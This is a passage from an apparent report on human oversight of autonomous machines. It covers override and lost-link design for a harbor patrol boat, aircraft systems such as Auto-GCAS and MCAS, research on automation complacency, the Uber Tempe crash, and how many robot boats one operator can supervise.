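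Engineers also lack an agreed way to prove that a humanoid will stay upright. Safety standards normally rate a protective function by its hourly rate of dangerous component failures. Prather and Keller argue that this measure suits balance poorly because a robot with no broken parts can still slip on a wet floor. They found no published standard tests for humanoid balance. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show in 2025 that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button.

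ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. It was still a committee draft in 2026. It excludes robots in homes and public places, where a fall would be most likely to hurt someone who didn't expect it.

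The draft also excludes robots that travel on water, so the harbor authority has to decide what "stop" should mean. If the boat cuts its engine in a one-knot current, it drifts about 31 meters a minute and could be in the ferry channel before a launch reaches it. For a boat, the equivalent of a category 2 stop is holding position with the engine running. This is usually safer, but if a swimmer is close to the propeller, the engine should stop at once, even if the boat then drifts. A single button can't serve both cases unless the software chooses between them, and the software might not detect the swimmer. Two buttons, labeled "hold" and "stop propeller", would leave the choice to the operator.

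### When the link fails

Neither button works if the radio link is down. The operator also can't tell the boat how to respond to the failure, so somebody has to decide that before the boat leaves the dock.

The boat can detect a failed link only by the absence of signals. One solution is for the console to send a short signal, called a heartbeat, every second. The boat begins its lost-link behavior after missing a set number of heartbeats in a row. If that number is too high, the boat may travel a long way with nobody in command, but if it is too low, the boat will keep interrupting its patrol unnecessarily.

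Suppose the radio loses three heartbeats in ten at random. Over an eight-hour patrol of 28,800 seconds, the expected number of times that the boat misses at least *k* in a row is about

28,800 × 0.7 × 0.3ᵏ.

This happens about once every eight nights if the boat waits for ten missed heartbeats, and about 49 times a night if it waits for only five. Real losses tend to come in bunches, such as when a ship passes in front of the antenna, so the authority should measure losses on its own radio before choosing a number.

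The designer must also choose what the boat does next, and no option is right everywhere. Holding position is sensible beside a quiet pier but dangerous in the channel. Returning to the dock may take the boat across the ferry's path with nobody watching, and a thief with a radio jammer could easily send the guard boat home. Continuing the patrol keeps the fuel dock guarded, but nobody can call the boat off if it makes a mistake. The authority could set different rules for different parts of the harbor, as long as operators can remember them. An operator who knows that the boat will wait at the north buoy can warn the ferry and send a launch to the right place.

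A link can also fail in one direction. If the boat still receives the console's signals but the console receives nothing from the boat, the operator may assume that the boat has gone to its holding point when it is still patrolling. A simple remedy is for the console to stop sending heartbeats when it stops receiving signals from the boat. The boat then detects silence too, and both treat the link as lost.

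An order that was safe when the operator sent it can be dangerous if a lost link delays it. For example, "Cross the channel now" might reach an autonomous boat four minutes late, when a ferry is in front of it. Each order should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the boat discards it and tells the operator.

### The time budget

An override can come too late even over a perfect link. The operator has to notice the danger and decide what to do, the radio has to deliver the order, and the boat has to carry it out. All of this must take less time than the hazard allows:

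*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(act) < *t*(hazard).

Suppose a boat is traveling at 30 knots, about 15.4 meters per second, when a kayak comes into view dead ahead. The video reaches the operator half a second late. The operator takes a second and a half to notice the kayak and another second to decide to turn. The order takes half a second to arrive, and the rudder takes another half second to respond. By the time the boat begins to turn, four seconds have passed and it has traveled 62 meters. That estimate is optimistic even for an operator who is already watching the screen.

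If the boat needs another 60 meters to turn clear, the operator must be able to see the kayak from at least 122 meters away. Suppose the camera can't show a kayak until it is 100 meters away. The boat would reach the kayak in about six and a half seconds, but the whole response takes nearly eight, so the boat would hit it even if the operator did everything right.

The authority could buy a better camera or slow the boat down. If the turn still takes 60 meters, the boat can travel at most 40 meters in the first four seconds, which limits it to 10 meters per second, or about 19 knots. The authority could also let the boat turn by itself, which would remove the operator's reaction time and both radio delays. Training the operator would help less, because two and a half seconds is already quick for noticing and deciding.

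The budget shrinks if the other vessel is also approaching. Two boats heading straight for each other, each at 30 knots, close about 123 meters in four seconds. Prather and Keller describe how the same reasoning applies to mobile robots under ISO 13855:2024, a standard for keeping people at a safe distance from machinery. Designers have to include the relative speed, the distance and the time to reach a safe state in the same calculation. By this logic, a boat's response time runs until the boat is safe, which may be well after it has accepted the order.

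### An aircraft that overrides its pilot

Some hazards allow so little time that a machine has to act first and let the person object afterwards. *Autonomous Horizons* leaves most decisions about when to use autonomy to the pilot, but allows a system to take over by itself when time is very short or lives are in immediate danger. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), an example in MITRE's guide, takes over in this way.

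The Air Force's collision avoidance system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. At the last moment when it can still prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

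The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked three principles: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and then avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains this order. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a recovery maneuver could fly a healthy plane into the ground. And if it keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will switch it off.

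Engineers tested what pilots would tolerate by asking them to fly toward terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when a pilot would pull up and the last moment when pulling up could still prevent a crash. If the system starts its recovery within this time, it can save an inattentive pilot without annoying an attentive one, who would already have pulled up. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms did the most to earn their trust. Test pilots have unusual experience of such systems, so other pilots may be slower to accept this one. The researchers also worried that pilots might trust the system too much and fly more recklessly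 because they expect it to step in.

Early versions let the pilot override the autopilot at any time. In an account quoted by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, recalled that an override lasting just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll (tilting the wings) and yaw (swinging the nose) during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder. An accidental nudge no longer cancels the recovery, but the pilot can cancel it with one hand by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

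The Air Force fielded the system on F-16s in 2014. The manufacturer credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during a high-speed training maneuver. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system rolled the jet upright while the student regained consciousness and joined in the pull-up.

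Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the software. This is easiest when the pilot was unconscious, and other cases are debatable. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited a different version of the software with three saves in the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, which had a product to sell, was sure of only one. According to Air Force statistics, the kind of crash the software is designed to prevent had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

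### Software that pilots could not counter in time

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that could move the controls without an order from the pilot. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It operated only while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. A Lion Air flight crashed after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The accidents killed all 346 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*.

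The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified three faults in MCAS itself. It relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could set it off. It could reset and push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. It also had too much authority over the trim, the setting of the tail surface that holds the nose up or down.

The pilots could override MCAS, and there was a procedure for doing so. But the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the agency that investigates US transport accidents, found that the crews did not respond as the safety assessment had assumed. They faced several alarms at once, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes as shaking, clacking and lighting up all over the cockpit. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would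 react to all these alerts together. The assessment allowed too little time for noticing and deciding, and each time MCAS pushed the nose down again, the crew had less time to finish responding.

Boeing's *737 Updates* explains that the redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors before acting, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. The FAA also required software that alerts pilots when the two sensors disagree.

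Auto-GCAS restricts the pilot more than MCAS did, since it locks some of the controls during a recovery. But it turns itself off when it detects unreliable data, performs one maneuver that pilots already know, and stops when the pilot presses a switch on the stick. The MCAS crews had to work out what was happening before they could choose the right procedure, while the aircraft kept pitching down. Boeing's original design would have met the bare requirement "The pilot shall be able to override MCAS." The NTSB recommended a more demanding test of how average pilots respond to a failure and all the cockpit alerts it would set off.

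## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

Even if the harbor boat's override worked in all 299 trials, the boat could still hit a kayak because its operator, six quiet hours into a shift, was looking at something else. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War and have found that people are very bad at supervising reliable machines.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what human supervisors can and cannot do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much as they could. She points out that this leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

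Monitoring an automatic system is hard. The plant's owners install a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. The operator can't follow its calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the harbor boat's rudder is slowly jamming, the autopilot may hold a straight course by correcting for the drag, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the rudder can't correct any further and the boat veers.

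Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process smoothly to a new setting, while novices repeatedly overshot it. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to see what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. And because people take over mainly when something has gone wrong, the task demands more skill than usual.

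Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. There is now some evidence from medicine that existing skills can also fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors' skills did fade, they did so within a few months, even though the doctors were experienced.

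### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened twelve times every half hour. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half hour of a two-hour watch.

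"Impossible" is too strong, since people still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But a harbor operator who misses a quarter of the kayaks is a weak safeguard. Mackworth's watchers also had a signal every two or three minutes and knew that more were coming, whereas a good patrol boat might need help only once a month.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

People also check a machine less when it has been working well and they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 people a simulated flight in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Sometimes the automation failed to correct a fault. People noticed 33% of these failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability alternated between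 high and low every ten minutes. They did well when they had only the gauges to watch. People thus seem to over-rely on automation partly as a way of dividing their attention, and a harbor operator who also answers the radio and writes reports will be more likely to do so.

Advice from a machine can mislead even experts who can see the evidence for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. A good product would be wrong less often, so the study measures how wrong suggestions affect radiologists, not how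 often radiologists would encounter them. The results help explain why the combinations of people and AI that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed often did worse than the better partner alone.

### Taking over

Most of the research on taking over comes from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, until an alarm sounds and the participant has to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that people took a little under three seconds on average. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet, or doing something that kept their eyes off the road. Where the average was longer, the times also varied more, so designing for the average driver will leave many others without enough time.

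In a simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, *"Take over!"* (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

More time does not help people who can't work out what is happening. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft they mainly monitored. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but when the nose was very high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as though this had caused the stall. The aircraft hit the water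 four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. That was nearly a hundred times as long as the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis took to respond.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

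| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking | Looking down |
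| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has turned the wheel | Steers left |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. It kept reclassifying the woman, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

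Uber's engineers built in the pause at 1.2 seconds because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second, without alerting the driver, for the driver to act or for the alarm to prove false. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from the woman, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

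The driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the console where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had removed several things that could have helped. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events. Uber then had the driver record them on a tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes when its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Managers rarely checked the videos of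 their drivers, though the checks they made had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in less than a year, and Uber had fired half of them.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and safety culture as contributing factors. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible because she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But she didn't lose concentration gradually, as Mackworth's watchers did. Her show began playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The record doesn't show whether she had formed a habit because the car was reliable or had decided to ignore the rules, and a company running 40 such cars had reason to plan for both.

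### Who takes the blame

Elish argues that accidents like this one produce a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

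Operators don't always get the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen displayed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians had no way of knowing about the failure. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

The Tempe crash supports Elish's prediction about who would be blamed, but it is a weaker example of an operator who could not have prevented the harm. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might be charged. In 2019, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Yet she might have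 prevented the death by looking at the road for two seconds. Elish's concept can still apply, because it requires only that the operator had limited control. The concept does not excuse the driver, but it makes it hard to defend an outcome in which she alone faced criminal punishment when others had designed the system to depend on her.

### When oversight protects a bad system

A human supervisor can also make a flawed system easier to approve, as Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms that agencies use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies rely on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore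 gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for tools that agencies should perhaps not be using at all.

Working conditions also make oversight harder. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, in remarks reproduced by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. The recruiter with less than a minute for each application is under the same time pressure.

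Arizona's rules are an example from outside Green's survey. Less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, the governor signed an order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its software failed. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to submit anything, so Uber didn't. The state asked for less assurance about the machine because a human was supervising it, but didn't ask whether that supervision worked.

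Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The proposal still allows human review, so it avoids the possible objection that an imperfect reviewer catches some errors and that keeping the algorithm without one would be worse. It puts the burden of proof on the agency. A harbor authority, for example, could not count its operator as a safeguard until it had measured how many kayaks operators notice during a night shift.

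### Keeping the operator active

If watching is the problem, a designer can give the supervisor something to do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators evidently wanted this. At one plant she knew of, they would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this remedy in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). They used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment, and people again missed most of the automation's failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. A harbor authority could copy this by having operators steer one leg of each patrol,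 but a single-day laboratory result doesn't establish that the benefit would last through months of night shifts.

People who review an AI's advice can stay engaged by making their own judgment first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in an experiment with 199 people. Some designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. A manager who wants quick decisions may be tempted to turn them off.

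### Alerting the operator earlier

Bainbridge thought that no one should have to notice rare problems unaided, and that an automatic system should sound an alarm and "fail obviously". In simulator studies, sound or vibration gets drivers back to the wheel sooner than a visual signal alone. But someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks, and too many alarms confuse people, as they did in the 737 MAX cockpits.

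An alert may also come too late. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its safety systems switched on, using 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average time drivers needed to take over in simulator studies. A driver absorbed in a television show might not have stopped in time.

Another approach is to alert drivers when they stop paying attention, before any hazard appears. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in each car and limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB said the second person and the cameras began to address the problem, but it did not report how much more attentive drivers had become.

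### Training for the takeover

Practice helps people handle the kinds of failure they have practiced. In the driving studies, participants who had already been through one takeover responded faster to the next. Bainbridge recommended simulators for the same reason, but observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies, and she thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also argued that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice on the job. A harbor authority that buys a more reliable boat may be tempted to cut its training budget, even though its operators may need more training.

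*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to the remedies. It argues that designers use training, procedures and automation to make people's work less variable, but that few of these solutions would work unless people kept adapting them to circumstances.

Training can't help a driver who isn't watching the road. Uber's three-week course included exercises with motorized dummies that stood in for pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out the driver's knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. The National Academies also found limited research and guidance on keeping human-AI teams effective at the boundaries of what the AI can do, where people are most likely to have to step in.

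### Letting the machine stop itself

The remaining option is to stop relying on the supervisor for anything urgent. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

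Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash with no reaction from the driver. The factory-fitted automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, tested a standard Volvo of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. In Uber's simulation of its revised software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

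When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own, and held its cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. Google had gone further years earlier because, according to Elish, it decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult situations. Waymo's driverless taxis, which have a low injury rate, are the largest trial so far of driving without relying on a person to take over.

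A machine that can stop itself must still detect when to stop, and Uber's software failed to do so for more than four seconds. The harbor authority can allow for such failures by restricting the boat to speeds and weather in which its sensors reliably detect a kayak in time. The operator can then do work that doesn't require fast reactions, such as deciding whether to send the boat out in fog.

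## Swarming boats under one supervisor

If a boat can avoid kayaks by itself, its operator has time to spare, and a harbor authority may ask that person to supervise several boats. The US Navy has been working toward having one person supervise several boats for more than a decade. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes the older arrangement as one uncrewed system with "many joysticks, many operators". That arrangement is especially burdensome on a warship, because every operator and technician needs a bunk and meals, which makes work for the rest of the crew.

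One attempt to change this is CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), autonomy software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) supplied to the Navy's Office of Naval Research. Boats that run it can work as a swarm, dividing a job among themselves. The Navy also chose CARACaS for the boats it uses to test its crews and equipment. According to JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, most of these test boats run by remote control with one operator each, and the aim is for one person to run a whole formation.

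### How CARACaS turns a mission into movement

*CARACaS Multi-Agent Maritime Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that JPL built for patrolling a harbor. It relies on a shared world model, a common record of the vessels in the area and the condition of the boats on patrol. If three boats guard the harbor, the record might list a ferry in the channel, an unidentified launch coming in from the south, a drifting dinghy, and a patrol boat that is low on fuel. Because the boats share this record, one boat can respond to a vessel that only another boat has detected.

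The next step is task recognition, in which the software identifies what needs doing. The harbor version had four main behaviors: patrol the area, track every vessel that enters, inspect vessels to infer their intent, and trail the suspicious ones. For the unidentified launch, the software creates a task to inspect it and, if the result is suspicious, a second task to trail it. In a simpler system, a person would have to notice the launch and order the inspection.

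Task allocation then matches boats to jobs. Sending the nearest boat to each job isn't always best. Suppose boat A could reach the launch in two minutes and the dinghy in three, while boat B would need four minutes for the launch and nine for the dinghy. Sending A to the launch and B to the dinghy takes a total of 11 minutes of travel, while swapping them takes seven. But an operator who sees boat A turn away from a suspicious launch two minutes away may think the boat is faulty and order it back, so the console should show which boat has which job.

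Each boat then plans a route and adjusts it to avoid hazards. It must also follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which depend partly on the kind of vessel in the way. For example, a motorboat must usually give way to a sailboat. JPL uses machine learning to classify vessels for this purpose, according to its *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles*.

The software repeats the process when the situation changes. If the boat inspecting the launch breaks down, the software makes a new list of tasks and can send another boat. A system organized this way gives a person several places to step in:

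| Stage | What the software produces | What a supervisor could change |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A list of vessels and the state of each patrol boat | Mark the "unidentified" launch as the harbor pilot's |
| Task recognition | A list of jobs | Add an inspection or cancel one |
| Task allocation | A boat for each job | Keep one boat at the fuel dock |
| Route planning | A path for each boat | Close an area or set a waypoint |
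| Collision avoidance | Changes of course and speed | Stop a boat or take over its steering |

A change near the top of the table affects everything below it. If the supervisor marks the launch as the pilot's, the software can drop the inspection, free the boat and send it back on patrol without three separate orders. A mistake spreads just as far. If the supervisor marked a smuggler's launch as the pilot's, every boat would leave it alone.

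A change near the bottom affects one boat, but the plan for the rest of the swarm still has to account for it. If the supervisor starts steering a boat by joystick and the world model doesn't record that the boat is unavailable, the software may continue to plan as if that boat were watching the north pier.

### Thirteen boats on the James River, four on Chesapeake Bay

The Navy held its first large demonstration over two weeks in August 2014, on the James River in Virginia. As many as 13 boats escorted an important Navy ship, then sped off to surround a simulated enemy vessel when it appeared, according to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014). JPL provided the core autonomy software, according to its *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*. The sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire.

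The announcement states that the boats used "either autonomous or remote control" but doesn't specify how many used each. The demonstration therefore doesn't prove that one person can supervise 13 autonomous boats.

The second demonstration, in 2016, used fewer boats but left more decisions to the software. Inside Defense reported that four boats patrolled a harbor-sized area of the lower Chesapeake Bay between September 6 and October 3. Since the first demonstration, engineers had added the ability to divide tasks among the boats, more behaviors and tactics, and better automatic classification of vessels from camera images.

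When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats decided among themselves which one should approach it. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious and got other boats to help track and trail it, while the rest continued the patrol. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) adds that the boats sent status updates to a human supervisor throughout.

On the James River, the boats had a known ship to protect and a known kind of threat to surround, while on the Chesapeake they had to find and judge vessels for themselves. The Navy's announcement doesn't give figures for how many vessels they missed or misjudged, so it is evidence that the boats could do the job, but not that they could do it reliably.

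### Was anyone in the loop?

JPL and the Navy described the 2016 demonstration in ways that seem to conflict. JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) credits task recognition with "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". The Office of Naval Research wrote that the boats worked "with only remote human supervision".

Both statements can be true because they concern different decisions. Wolf and colleagues explain that nobody had to assign tasks to the boats during the mission, but the software supported a supervisor who monitored the mission and dealt with exceptions. So a person was on the loop for the mission as a whole, but not in the loop for deciding which boat should inspect which vessel. Under the rule the Navy announced in 2014, a sailor would be in the loop for any decision to fire. The two descriptions support DiNapoli's complaint about these terms.

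The difference affects staffing. A harbor authority might plan for no operator if it read only JPL's sentence, or hire one for every boat if it read only the Navy's. Neither sentence specifies how many boats a supervisor could help at once.

A month without human tasking also does not prove that boats will never need it, because the exceptions that call for a person may just be rare.

### How many boats one person can handle

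Computer scientists at Brigham Young University worked out a simple estimate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare this with the interaction time, which is how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. The number of robots that one person can run, which they call fan-out, is

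fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose each boat can run for 90 seconds without attention, and each interaction takes 15 seconds. After dealing with the first boat, the operator has time to deal with six others before it needs attention again, so the operator can handle seven boats. Under joystick control, a boat's neglect time is close to zero, so the formula gives only one boat.

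The "plus one" applies only if a boat keeps working while the operator deals with it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* allows for robots that don't by making the last term the share of the interaction during which the robot remains active. If the boats stop and wait for instructions, this share is zero and the operator can handle only six.

A high fan-out is not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A harbor authority could double the number of boats per operator by slowing them down, but they would patrol much less water. The task also limits how many boats are useful. If there are only two piers to guard, a third boat may add little, and seven would get in each other's way.

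### Why the real number is lower

Interaction time tends to grow with the size of the fleet, though the formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking on all the robots and picking one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and remembering gets harder when they are in different situations.

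A small increase makes a noticeable difference. Suppose an interaction takes 15 seconds with one boat and one second more for each additional boat on the screen. For *n* boats, it takes 14 + *n* seconds, so the largest workable fleet satisfies

*n* = 90 ÷ (14 + *n*) + 1.

The solution is about 5.6, so the operator can handle five boats instead of seven.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than people left the robots alone in practice. Videotapes showed that users often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, and that they gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it to work out small problems. Olsen and Wood got better results by timing how long each robot stayed active after a command.

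*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this problem into the formula by separating the time a robot can run by itself from the time a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots a person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets less accurate. In the study, the two most common older formulas both overestimated this number. The team includes Goodrich and Matthew Johnson of Coactive Design.

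Suppose the harbor boats can run on their own for 90 seconds, but the operator checks each one after 45. The operator can then handle four boats, because 45 ÷ 15 + 1 = 4. This is under-reliance, as with the early Mars rovers. An operator who thinks the boats can run for three minutes relies on them too much, and finds some of them idle or in trouble. To avoid both mistakes, the operator needs a good idea of what the software can do, so better software alone is not enough.

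### When several boats need help at once

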